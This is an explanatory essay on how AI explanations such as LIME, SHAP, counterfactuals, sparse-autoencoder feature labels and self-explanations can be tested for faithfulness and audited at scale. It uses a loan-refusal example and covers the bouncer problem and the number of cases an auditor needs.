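# Checking AI explanations at scale and designing interfaces that help people understand them

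## What an AI explanation is and what checking one involves

An AI explanation is a statement, score or picture offered as the reason for a model's output, or as an account of what some part of the model does. A model here is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a refusal. Its inner state can consist of millions of interdependent values, and Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* calls conveying that state to people extremely challenging. Researchers have therefore built explainers, which are methods or additional models that produce explanations automatically.

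Explainers now produce far more explanations than anyone can read, which leaves open how to check whether they are true and how to present them so that readers understand the system rather than merely feel informed.

### One refusal, four kinds of explanation

Suppose a lender's model is at first a short formula. It uses three input factors, or items of input: yearly income, existing debt and years in the current job. The formula adds one point for every £1,000 of income, subtracts two for every £1,000 of debt and adds three for every year in the job. The lender makes an offer to anyone who scores at least 40. An applicant with an income of £30,000, debts of £10,000 and five years in her job scores 25, so the lender refuses her.

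The lender could send her a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input factor a number for its share in the output. One of the two methods that dominate the literature is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many copies of the application, blanks out some input factors in each, and runs the model on them. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies nearest to the original most heavily and keeping only a few input factors. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

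*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the model's average prediction, adds the applicant's input factors one at a time, and measures how far each moves the prediction. The order can affect the result, so SHAP averages each factor's effect over every possible order. The averaged effects add up to the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this applicant.

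A reader can check the sum by hand for the lender's formula, because in a plain weighted sum with independent input factors, each SHAP share is just the weight times the applicant's distance from the average. Say the average applicant earns £40,000, owes £6,000 and has seven years in the job, and so scores 49 points. Our applicant's income lowers her score by 10 points, her debt by 8 and her shorter time in the job by 6, a total of 24, which takes her from 49 to 25. Averaging over orders only matters when input factors interact. If the formula also took 20 points from anyone with both a low income and high debts, the whole penalty would fall on whichever of the two factors was added last, and SHAP would assign 10 points to each. The number of combinations doubles with every input factor, so SHAP programs usually estimate the shares. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*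 (2026) still counts Shapley values, the game-theory quantity behind SHAP, among the most popular approaches to explainability.

A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses almost the same example, in which the applicant learns that the lender refused her on an income of £30,000 and would have made an offer at £45,000. This holds under the formula, where either earning another £15,000 or paying off £7,500 of debt would bring her to 40 points. Wachter and colleagues expect that, in many situations, several such alternatives will help more than the single smallest change, because some things are easier to change than others. Income is her biggest problem by SHAP share, but debt may be the one she can do something about.

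The other two kinds of explanation need a richer model, so suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads the whole file, including the bank statements and covering letter. Such a model is a network of neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from other units, weighs and adds them, and passes on one number, called its activity. The neurons are arranged in layers, which process the text in turn. It is hard to explain the network by naming what each neuron responds to, because a single neuron is often active in unrelated contexts. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a hypothesised cause called superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than a layer has dimensions by storing them as overlapping patterns of activity.

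A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to split a layer's activity into a much larger number of parts, only a few of which are active at any moment. Each part, called an SAE feature, is a direction in the model's internal activity, meaning one fixed pattern across the layer. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration on a one-layer language model. A person looks at the texts on which an SAE feature is active and writes a label for it, such as "overdue payments". In automated interpretability, one language model writes the label and another scores it.

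That label explains a part of the model. To explain the refusal, someone also has to show that the SAE feature was active on this applicant's file and that the output would have changed without it.

An explanation can also be written in prose. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an output, such as a sentence saying that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. It is the easiest of the four kinds to read but has the weakest guarantee of accuracy, because the model generates it like any other text, and nothing in that process forces it to match the computation behind the refusal. There is somewhat more reason to trust a chain of thought, since the model writes it before the answer and can draw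 on it, though it doesn't have to.

### Truth, understanding and action

People who ask whether an explanation is good tend to treat three questions as one: whether it is true of the model, whether it helps the reader understand the model better, and whether the reader then acts better.

Truth here means faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation is true of the model it describes. This differs from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation seems right to a reader. In American credit law, for example, lenders must give specific reasons to people they refuse. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, cites an official interpretation that a lender must disclose the factor its system actually scored, even if the applicant cannot see why it is relevant. The example given is the age of a car, which would be a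 faithful reason but could look absurd to the applicant. The circular does not allow the lender to tick the closest reason on a standard form instead if that reason looks sensible but is false. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the input or the model and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

Researchers measure a reader's understanding of an explanation by what the reader can do with it. In forward simulation, for example, a person predicts what the model will output on a new case. What counts as acting better depends on the reader's role. A loan officer acts better through appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An applicant acts better by contesting a mistaken refusal or making a change that gets her the loan.

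In the loan case, the answer to any one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no. If the lender gave the applicant the complete model on a disk, the explanation would be completely faithful, but she would learn nothing from it. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar dispute, in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The company has to describe what it did so that the customer can understand which personal data it used, and how.

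Now suppose she is told, as a rule of thumb, that this lender refuses people who earn less than £45,000. The rule misdescribes the original formula, because someone on £30,000 with five years in the job and no debt scores 45 and gets an offer. But people who knew nothing about the lender will predict a fair number of decisions correctly with it, and if she applies again once her salary reaches £45,000, she will get the loan. LIME's weighted sum can likewise be useful without describing the whole model, which it matches only near one application. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is highly non-linear even near that application, a faithful explanation of this form may not exist.

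She may also understand the formula and be no better off. She might have no way to earn another £15,000, or the lender might retrain the model before she does, and a counterfactual holds only for the model that made the decision. Conversely, the instruction to pay off £7,500 and reapply works whether or not she learns how the formula weighs debt against income. Wachter and colleagues build much of their case on helping a person to act "rather than merely understand". A survey in which applicants call their letters clear and helpful measures plausibility, so it can't be used to answer any of the three questions.

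### Four kinds of reader

Which question matters most depends on who is reading the explanation. Liao and Vaughan (2023) argue in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* that no single form of transparency suits all of the developers, business decision-makers, auditors, users and people affected by a system. Four readers are enough for the loan example.

Wachter and colleagues propose that an explanation should help the affected person, here the applicant, understand why the lender refused her, give her grounds to contest the refusal, and show her what she could change. Her legal position is unsettled. The CFPB circular required specific and accurate reasons however complex the algorithm, but PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists it among the guidance that the bureau pulled back in May 2025. The duty to give reasons comes from older rules, which the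 circular interpreted. Colorado's act goes further. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), it lets people ask to see and correct the data behind an adverse decision, and ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. The act takes effect in January 2027, although a federal court order restricts its enforcement for now.

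The decision-maker is the loan officer who sees the model's recommendation and signs off on it. The officer must decide whether to follow it for this applicant, and an explanation helps if the officer can compare it with information the model lacks. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a doctor who sees that a model predicts flu because of sneezing and headache, with the absence of fatigue counting against it. The doctor can weigh those reasons against medical knowledge. Similarly, a loan officer might know that the applicant's employer is about to repay the debt on file.

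Developers care more about recurring faults than about any one applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical model in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. This flaw is very hard to spot in the raw data but easy to spot when the ID number appears in the explanations. Developers can also usually inspect the model's internals, so labels on SAE features are more useful to them than to anyone else here.

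The outside auditor needs to know whether the explanations the other three receive are true across all the decisions, and cannot rely on the lender's assurance that they are.

What any of them can find out also depends on the explanation interface, the part of a product through which people see, question and manipulate explanations. The applicant's letter is a very simple interface, and she cannot question it.

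### Auditing explanations and auditing with them

*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) uses a recent book's definition of an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. Diakopoulos mainly emphasizes the auditor's independence, and suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" is a better word when a product team examines its own work. When the claims being audited are explanations, someone other than the explainer systematically checks whether they are faithful.

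That is different from using explanations to audit a model, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The program classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly, but LIME's explanations showed that it was a bad model because it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An auditor could similarly check explanations of the lender's refusals for the influence of factors such as the applicant's postcode.

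But such an audit is only as reliable as the explanations it uses. If the lender's feature attributions understate the weight of the postcode, an auditor who relies on them will clear a model that sorts people by neighbourhood. In discussing LIME, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) notes that people use explanations to decide whether to trust a model, but that it "is not obvious" whether the explanations deserve trust. The first note of the CFPB circular warns that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must still be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. Auditors therefore have to check the explanations before they use them to audit the model, or at least at the same time.

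Checking explanations in bulk is harder than producing them, because producing one takes so little time. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a model made of 1,000 decision trees.

The main obstacle to checking explanations of loan refusals is access. Each letter goes to one applicant, and nobody outside the lender holds the full set. Lenders have motives to keep it that way; Wachter and colleagues mention trade secrets and the fear that applicants will game the system. Even an auditor who could judge every letter perfectly, working from a random sample of 200 out of 100,000 refusals, would miss a fault that affects one letter in 500 about two times in three. Real auditors face further difficulties, since people who volunteer their letters are not a random sample, and judging even one letter may require running the model on altered applications, which the lender has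 to allow.

An auditor may have full access to a model's SAE features and still have too many to check. Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection of autoencoders, covers three sites in every layer of the company's Gemma 3 language models. The versions that *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined have about 16,000 or 262,000 SAE features each. At one minute per label, one person would need more than two working years to label the larger size for one site in one layer. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a similar collection for the Qwen models, has about 80,000 SAE features at each of the 64 layers of one model, or over five million in all. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) extracted up to 34 million from one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which would take one person about 280 working years to label at the same pace.

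Reasoning texts are fewer, one per decision, but they are long. If the lender's language model writes 2,000 words of reasoning on each of 100,000 applications, one person reading full time at an ordinary speed would need about seven years to read them all. That person would still not know whether the decisions followed from the reasoning.

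## Faithfulness: whether an explanation is true of the model

Checking explanations in bulk requires a faithfulness test that works on a single explanation. Researchers have proposed many such tests, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these tests can give conflicting results for the same explanation. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, the model's accuracy, and stability, which means that similar inputs get similar explanations.

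In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) give evidence that all of these can diverge. They trained four image classifiers to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers and gave each one an explainer that draws a heatmap, in which the brightest pixels are supposed to have mattered most. To test a heatmap, they blanked out the image's pixels, starting with those brightest in the heatmap, and tracked the classifier's confidence in its original answer. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should drop sharply early on, so a low average over the whole process (the "Deletion AUC") is a good result.

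The least accurate classifier, a small vision transformer called ViT-Tiny, had the most faithful heatmaps. Its balanced accuracy, which gives every defect class equal weight, was 80%, compared with 90% for the two most accurate classifiers. Its deletion score, where lower means more faithful, was 0.21, while theirs were about 0.5. An inaccurate model can have faithful heatmaps because a faithful heatmap shows what the model based its decision on, even when that was a bad reason.

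DenseNet121 had the highest median stability but the worst deletion score. Its heatmaps were stable because they highlighted much the same regions whatever the wafer looked like. Explanations that are identical for every input get a perfect stability score, even when they are false.

The most plausible heatmaps were not the most faithful on a second dataset, which contained photographs of manufactured objects on which people had marked the defects. ViT-Tiny's heatmaps overlapped the marked areas most, and an inspector would presumably have found them the most convincing, but they had the worst deletion score of the four. Jia and colleagues trained each classifier only once for that comparison, so the exact ranking may not hold up.

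### Removing input factors and keeping them

The deletion test is one of several tests that remove input factors and rerun the model. Shanklin and colleagues describe two simpler ones, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020 for explanations that pick out the important words in a text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score when the tester deletes the chosen words. A large fall counts in the explanation's favour, since the model evidently depended on those words. Sufficiency is the fall when only the chosen words remain. Here a small fall is good, because it means those words are enough to support the output.

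Feature attributions can also be tested more strictly because they are numerical. To measure explanation infidelity (Yeh and colleagues, 2019), a tester changes the input in many ways, uses the attributions to predict how much each change will move the score, and averages the squared errors. If the changes set input factors to their average values, the infidelity of the SHAP shares for the lender's points formula is zero. For example, raising the refused applicant's income to the average adds 10 points to her score, which is exactly the size of income's SHAP share. The same holds for her debt and her time in the job.

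The numbers match because each factor in that formula works independently of the others. Now suppose the lender approves anyone with high income or high savings, and this applicant has both. An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and removing a factor means setting it to low.

| Question | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the output fall if this factor alone goes? | 0 | 0 |
| How far does this factor alone raise the output? | 1 | 1 |
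| What is its Shapley value? | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose an applicant has high income and high savings, and either is enough to get her the loan. Removing one leaves the approval unchanged, so removal gives each factor a score of 0. Adding either one to an applicant with neither turns a refusal into an approval, so addition gives each a score of 1. The Shapley calculation averages each factor's effect over the two orders in which they can be added. The first factor added changes the output from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing, so each averages 0.5.

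All three pairs of numbers are correct. The zeros mean that she could lose either one of her income and savings and still get the loan, and the ones mean that either one alone would have been enough. The halves split the credit for the approval equally, so that it adds up to 1. An explanation that names only her income is therefore perfectly sufficient but has a comprehensiveness of zero.

The Shapley values would still be 0.5 each if the lender required both income and savings to be high. In that case, she would lose the loan if either were removed, and neither would be enough alone, so the first two rows of the table would swap. She therefore cannot tell from the Shapley values whether it is safe to spend her savings before she applies.

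### What it means to remove something

With most real models, testers have no neutral way to remove a factor. If a tester blanks out words or pixels, the model receives an input unlike anything in its training data, and its confidence may fall because the input is strange rather than because the evidence is gone. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedy, which is to retrain the model on data without the supposedly important information. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and it tests a different model from the one the explanation was about.

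The wafer audit shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. Jia and colleagues first replaced pixels with zeros, the background value. When they blurred the pixels instead, ViT-Tiny fell from first to third of the four classifiers, and the one that had been third rose to first. They suggest that blurring a compact cluster of defects into its surroundings may leave enough of it for the classifier to recognise. They also argue that zeros suit wafer maps better because a zero there stands for an empty spot, but using zeros for another kind of input would need its own justification.

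Changing the explainer had as large an effect. RISE, an explainer that works on any image classifier, covers the image with thousands of random masks and gives the most weight to areas that tend to be visible when the classifier is confident. On the wafers, all four classifiers had deletion scores between 0.09 and 0.13 with RISE, better than with any of the original explainers. RISE probably had an advantage, because its masks set pixels to zero, as the deletion test does. On the photographs, RISE did worse than the original explainer for three of the four classifiers.

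Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score applies to a particular combination of model, explainer and removal method. On this view, calling an explainer faithful means little without naming the model and the removal method.

### Random weights and rival explainers

Another test changes the model instead of the input. Adebayo and colleagues applied it to heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The tester replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, runs the explainer again and compares the two explanations. If they look alike, the explanation cannot depend on what the model learned, however convincing it is. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still misrepresent the model.

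A similar check undermined a line of research on language models. Researchers had trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's internal activity, and took the probes' success as evidence that the model had learned grammar. According to Madsen and colleagues, later work found that probes did equally well on untrained models.

Auditors can also run two explainers on the same output and compare the factors each ranks highest, including their order and sign. The results often differ, which Krishna and colleagues (2022) called the disagreement problem. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) report that SHAP and LIME ranked factors differently in their earlier work on food security in Madagascar.

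Two explainers can disagree and both be right, as an explainer based on removal and one based on Shapley values would in the income-or-savings case. Agreement is also weak evidence that they are right, since two explainers may share a fault, such as relying on the same unrealistic inputs. A mismatch gives an auditor a reason to look closer, starting with whether the two explainers were measuring the same thing.

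### The three choices behind a test

Shanklin and colleagues offer a general way to find this out. They write a test of faithfulness as a formula with three parts, which they call the faithfulness functional:

faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω)], with each comparison ω drawn from ν

The first choice is ν, the set of comparisons that count, each between the real input and an altered one. The second is ℓ, the rule for grading the model's response in each comparison, which determines what the tester takes the explanation to claim. The third is A, which combines the grades into one number, usually by averaging. Comprehensiveness compares the real input with the input without the chosen words, and the grade is the fall in the score. Because this is the only comparison, there is nothing to average. Sufficiency compares the real input with the chosen words alone and reverses the grade, so that a small fall counts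 as good.

They rewrote eight published tests in this form and found three broad kinds of claim. Some tests treat attributions as predictions of how the score will change, some check whether the output depends on the chosen factors, and some check whether those factors are enough to support it. To show that these differences matter, they built a small model with four input factors and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one factor at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compared three explanations of that score.

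| Attributions to the four factors | Average squared error (low is good) | Fall when only the top two remain (low is good) | Fall when the top two go (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best in one column. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single factor, but its top two factors alone produce a score of only 1 out of 20.

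Shanklin and colleagues argue that these results differ because a list of factors, or a set of numbers, does not make a definite claim by itself. Someone has to decide what readers should take it to mean before anyone can check whether it is true. They argue that better measurement would not make the results agree, because each test already computes its own quantity exactly. They also do not think the tests rest on rival ideas of faithfulness, since every test checks an explanation against how the model responds to altered inputs.

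They advise auditors to make that decision openly and justify it by the setting. The reasons can come from the form of the explanation and what it explains, the rules on what it must disclose, or the purpose of the disclosure. They apply this advice to American credit notices, using a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. The procedure compares a refused applicant with the profile of an approved one, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

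There are two reasons to compare a refused applicant with a profile near the cut-off. The notice explains why the lender refused her rather than approving her, and one method suggested in the official guidance compares her with applicants at or just above the passing score. The bank's researchers allow for such a profile, although their own illustration uses a much stronger applicant.

The setting helps less when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to her risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 by themselves, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to the credit history and the credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower her risk score by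 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, she would not know from the notice to check it.

Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone would work in this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing one of them leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives neither factor any importance. Shanklin and colleagues give auditors useful grounds to demand a justification for a test, but don't tell them which test to run. Their formula also covers only attributions and lists of selected factors, and it excludes tests that alter the model itself. A lender can still pick the most favorable test after seeing the results, so an auditor would want the choice recorded beforehand.

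### What a single score can hide

Ralinirina and colleagues instead combine two tests in one "Trust Score". The first, robustness (their word for stability), measures how little an explanation changes when they add slight noise to the input. The second, fidelity, measures how the prediction changes when they replace the top-ranked factors with average values. By default, the Trust Score is the mean of the two. They computed it for both SHAP and LIME explanations of each of six models of malnutrition in Madagascar, using 253 records with 83 input factors.

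Averaging stability and fidelity into one score hides which of the two is weak. SHAP scored 0.80 overall on XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, and 0.81 on a neural network that the researchers had trained with safeguards against memorising the data. Despite these nearly equal averages, stability was 0.98 on XGBoost and 0.75 on the neural network, while fidelity was 0.62 and 0.87 respectively.

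The fidelity half has a more basic problem, which is that the researchers interpret its values backwards. Fidelity is 1 minus the relative change in the prediction, so it approaches 1 when removing the top factors changes nothing. The researchers instead treat a value near 1 as a sign that removal noticeably shifts the prediction. When they removed LIME's top three factors from the original neural network, fidelity was 0.98. They concluded that the three factors were important, although by the formula the prediction had moved by less than 2%.

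Using the relative change itself as the measure of fidelity, and leaving everything else in the published tables the same, moves XGBoost with SHAP from seventh of the twelve combinations to first. Its stability would still be suspect, because on some inputs SHAP gave every factor a value of zero. The researchers had to add a tiny constant before they could calculate stability. Two all-zero explanations count as identical, so an explainer can raise its stability by producing them.

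Ralinirina and colleagues acknowledge that a single number loses nuance, and they advise caution with the score when a model has badly overfitted its data. Reporting the score's two halves separately would help. It would also help to compare the results with those from removing factors at random, which would show whether the explainer's ranking does better than chance.

### A limit on feature attribution

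Even a correctly calculated attribution may not answer the reader's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each factor, each factor gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which sums the model's sensitivity to each factor along a path from a baseline input to the real one. The theorem does not cover LIME.

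It also requires two conditions. First, the factor must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the reader is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to behave one way inside that range and vary freely outside it, as reasonably sized neural networks can.

Under these conditions, the theorem shows that no rule for reading an attribution is guaranteed to beat a coin toss at telling whether the output rises or falls as a factor increases a little. For the worst-case models of each kind, the rule's chance of recognising a rising model and its chance of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss. The same limit applies to telling whether the factor has any effect at all.

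For example, if a lender scores people on income alone, completeness fixes the SHAP value for income at the applicant's score minus the average score. An applicant who scores 25 against an average of 49 gets −24. The value would be −24 whether earning slightly more would raise or lower her score, as long as the average stayed at 49.

Real models may seldom be the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for one family of very simple curves, the sign of the attribution is misleading more than a quarter of the time on average. In experiments, they tested neural networks trained on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method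 did well on the images.

Some uses of attribution remain valid despite the theorem. Most methods give correct results for linear models such as the points formula, and a model's gradient, its rate of change at the input, reliably shows the effect of very small changes. Shapley values still correctly divide a difference among factors. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times. In their example with ten factors and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a real effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of factors.

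*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with just one group of correlated factors. It also reports a positive result for attributions to groups of factors. For the income-or-savings rule, a group attribution would give the pair a credit of 1 instead of dividing the credit between income and savings.

### Models that are interpretable by design

If explanations added afterwards come without a guarantee, a lender could choose a model that does not need them. Rudin argued in 2019, in Madsen and colleagues' summary, that black boxes are too risky for high-stakes decisions because nobody can be sure of explaining them faithfully, and that a model designed to be readable need not be less accurate. The points formula is such a model, since the lender can print it in the letter and the applicant can recompute her own score.

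Madsen and colleagues think there have been few successes beyond such basic models. Most firms lack the expertise to build a custom interpretable model, and the simple ones they could use, such as decision trees, are not competitive with ready-made neural networks.

More ambitious designs are often readable only in part. Some networks assign attention weights to intermediate values computed by an opaque part of the network. Each value may mix information from several words, so the weights may not be the ranking of words they appear to be. Other networks answer a question by chaining modules with names like "find" and "filter". The chain is easy to follow, but each module is a black box and may not do what its name suggests.

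One alternative they favour is to train a model so that tests of faithfulness work on it. In an earlier study, Madsen and other researchers trained the language model RoBERTa to cope with missing words, so that text with words masked out was no longer unusual input. They could then run the removal test on the model itself without retraining it, and they reported no loss of performance. The technique relies on a special token that stands for a missing word, and in 2024 they had not yet extended it to models that write text one token at a time.

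A lender with a readable model must also decide what to report about it. The income-or-savings rule can be stated in full in one sentence, but a lender that has to give a number for how much the applicant's income mattered must still choose between 0, 0.5 and 1. If the letter states the rule itself, the applicant can work out all three.

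## Auditing the explanations a provider gives to the people it decides about

Most of the faithfulness tests in the previous section require someone to run the model again, on altered inputs or with altered weights. People refused a loan can't do that. They have only the decision and a letter explaining it, and the lender has an interest in which reasons the letter gives, because an applicant could use some of them in a discrimination claim. The lender also controls both the model and the explainer. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) cites earlier research showing that providers can manipulate common explainers to give the explanations they want.

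### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a provider that explains its own decisions to a nightclub bouncer. A bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour won't say so, since such discrimination is illegal. He might instead tell a man that he can't come in because of his white shoes. The man can check that his shoes are white and that he was refused, but not whether the bouncer refuses everyone in white shoes.

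In the formal version, a model makes yes-or-no decisions from some factors that are legitimate and others that the provider does not want to admit using, because they are illegal or commercially secret. A proper explanation in this framework is a condition that leads to the same decision for everyone who meets it. The recipient can confirm that she meets the condition and that it fits her decision. But there is always some rule built only from legitimate factors that would have produced the same decision for her, and the provider can explain that rule instead of the one it used.

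Exactly half of all possible rules based on legitimate factors fit any one decision, because every rule that accepts a person has an opposite rule that refuses her. A single recipient therefore cannot refute a single explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan apply this result to Facebook's explanations of why a user sees an advertisement, which earlier researchers had found incomplete and sometimes misleading.

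Two recipients can do better by comparing their cases. If the man sees someone else walk in wearing white shoes, he knows that the bouncer lied. Similarly, suppose the lender tells our applicant, who owes £10,000, that it refuses everyone with debts above £8,000. If she meets someone the lender approved with debts of £12,000, she knows that the explanation is false. This works because the lender stated a condition that guarantees refusal. If its letter had only listed SHAP shares, the two applicants' letters would not conflict, because the other applicant's income could have made up for his debts.

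Le Merrer and Trédan define a stricter kind of conflict called an incoherent pair, in which two applicants match on every legitimate factor but receive different decisions. One such pair proves that the provider used some other factor. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a model that relies on a forbidden factor always has at least one incoherent pair, so a search of every possible input would find it. Nobody can search that many inputs in practice, so an auditor's chance of finding a pair depends on how common the pairs are.

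To estimate this, they trained 30 small neural networks on a public dataset of 1,000 German bank customers, described by 24 factors. They treated four factors as forbidden: employment, sex and personal status, age, and being a foreigner. When they gave a customer another customer's values for all four, the network's credit rating changed in 4.25% of cases. When they swapped only sex and personal status, it changed in 0.27%. They calculate that a tester who wants 99% confidence would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second. Those figures correspond to 99.9% confidence, and 99% would require about 106 and 1,700 pairs.

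A consumer organisation could check a few hundred pairs, and the paper concludes only that an isolated user could hardly detect the deception. Getting the pairs is harder. The experimenters could change a customer's age and run the network again, but applicants who pool their letters will seldom find someone with the same income, debts and work history. A tester who invents applications needs the provider to accept them, and the provider can limit how many it answers. Failing to find a pair also doesn't prove that the provider is honest.

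Strong discrimination is easier to detect than weak discrimination. Suppose anyone the lender approves from a disadvantaged group would also have been approved as a member of the favoured group. The chance that a matched pair conflicts is then P(1 − α), where P is the favoured group's approval rate and α is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by P. As a rule of thumb, American employment regulators treat an α below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. If α is 0.8 and the lender approves half of the favoured group, one matched pair in ten conflicts, and checking 44 pairs gives a 99% chance of finding at least one conflict.

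### How many letters an auditor needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study an auditor who has to work with whatever cases turn up. The auditor could be a regulator or a group of users who pool their letters. They define a local explanation as a region around the applicant's case and a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions there.

The clearest example is Anchors, an explainer that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published two years after LIME. An anchor gives ranges for some of the input factors, and the model nearly always makes the same decision when those factors fall within them. For example, an anchor might say that applicants with income below £35,000 and debts above £8,000 are refused. LIME's weighted sum also fits the definition, although its region is only implicit. SHAP does not fit, because it is unclear which region or rule its shares describe.

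The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor sets a threshold γ for the share of wrong predictions that makes a rule unacceptable, such as 10%.
2. A number of cases, n, arrive at random from the population that the provider serves.
3. The provider gives its decision and a local explanation for each case.
4. The auditor estimates what share of the explanations are unacceptable.

The auditor cannot choose the cases or see inside the model. The only available check is to take the rule in one person's letter and compare it with the decisions that other people in the same region received. In symbols, if f is the model, R the region around case x, and g the rule for that region, the local loss at x is

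L(x) = Pr[g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ lies in R]

where x′ is another random case. The auditor wants to know the explainability loss, which is the probability that L(x) is at least γ for a random x. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg count unacceptable explanations instead of averaging the errors, because the same average could come from a few terrible explanations or from many mediocre ones. The estimate counts as accurate if it is within a tolerance ε₂ of the true share, with some leeway, ε₁, in where exactly the threshold lies.

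How many cases this takes depends mainly on how often other people fall inside a region. The *locality* of an explainer, λ, is the probability that a random case falls inside the smallest region it produces. The upper bound shows that one auditing method succeeds with roughly

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The method splits the cases into two halves and uses the second half to test the explanations in the first. If every region holds at least a tenth of the population, and γ and ε₁ are both 0.1, the second term comes to 100,000.

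The lower bound shows that small regions are a problem for every auditing method. For any auditor and almost any population, there is a model and an explainer with locality λ that will defeat the audit if the number of cases is no more than

c₀/(ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where ε is the larger of the two tolerances and c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. Defeat here means that the auditor's estimate is inaccurate at least a third of the time. When the tolerances are small, this number grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, as the upper bound does. An auditor might hope to combine weak evidence from many regions, so the proof constructs models for which a handful of cases in a region give no information at all about the quality of its explanation.

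λ can become very small. Suppose there are 20 input factors, cases are spread evenly and independently over the range of each, and a region covers half of every range. The region holds (1/2)²⁰ of the population, or about one case in a million. In a pool of 100,000 letters, the expected number of other people in that region is about 0.1, so the auditor will usually have nothing to compare the explanation with. With the same tolerances as before, the upper bound rises to about ten billion cases, more than the number of people alive.

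In this example, with the constants used in the proof and tolerances of 1%, the lower bound guarantees failure only for pools of up to about 130 cases. But it grows quickly with the number of factors. With 100 factors instead of 20, it is about 2 × 10²⁴ cases.

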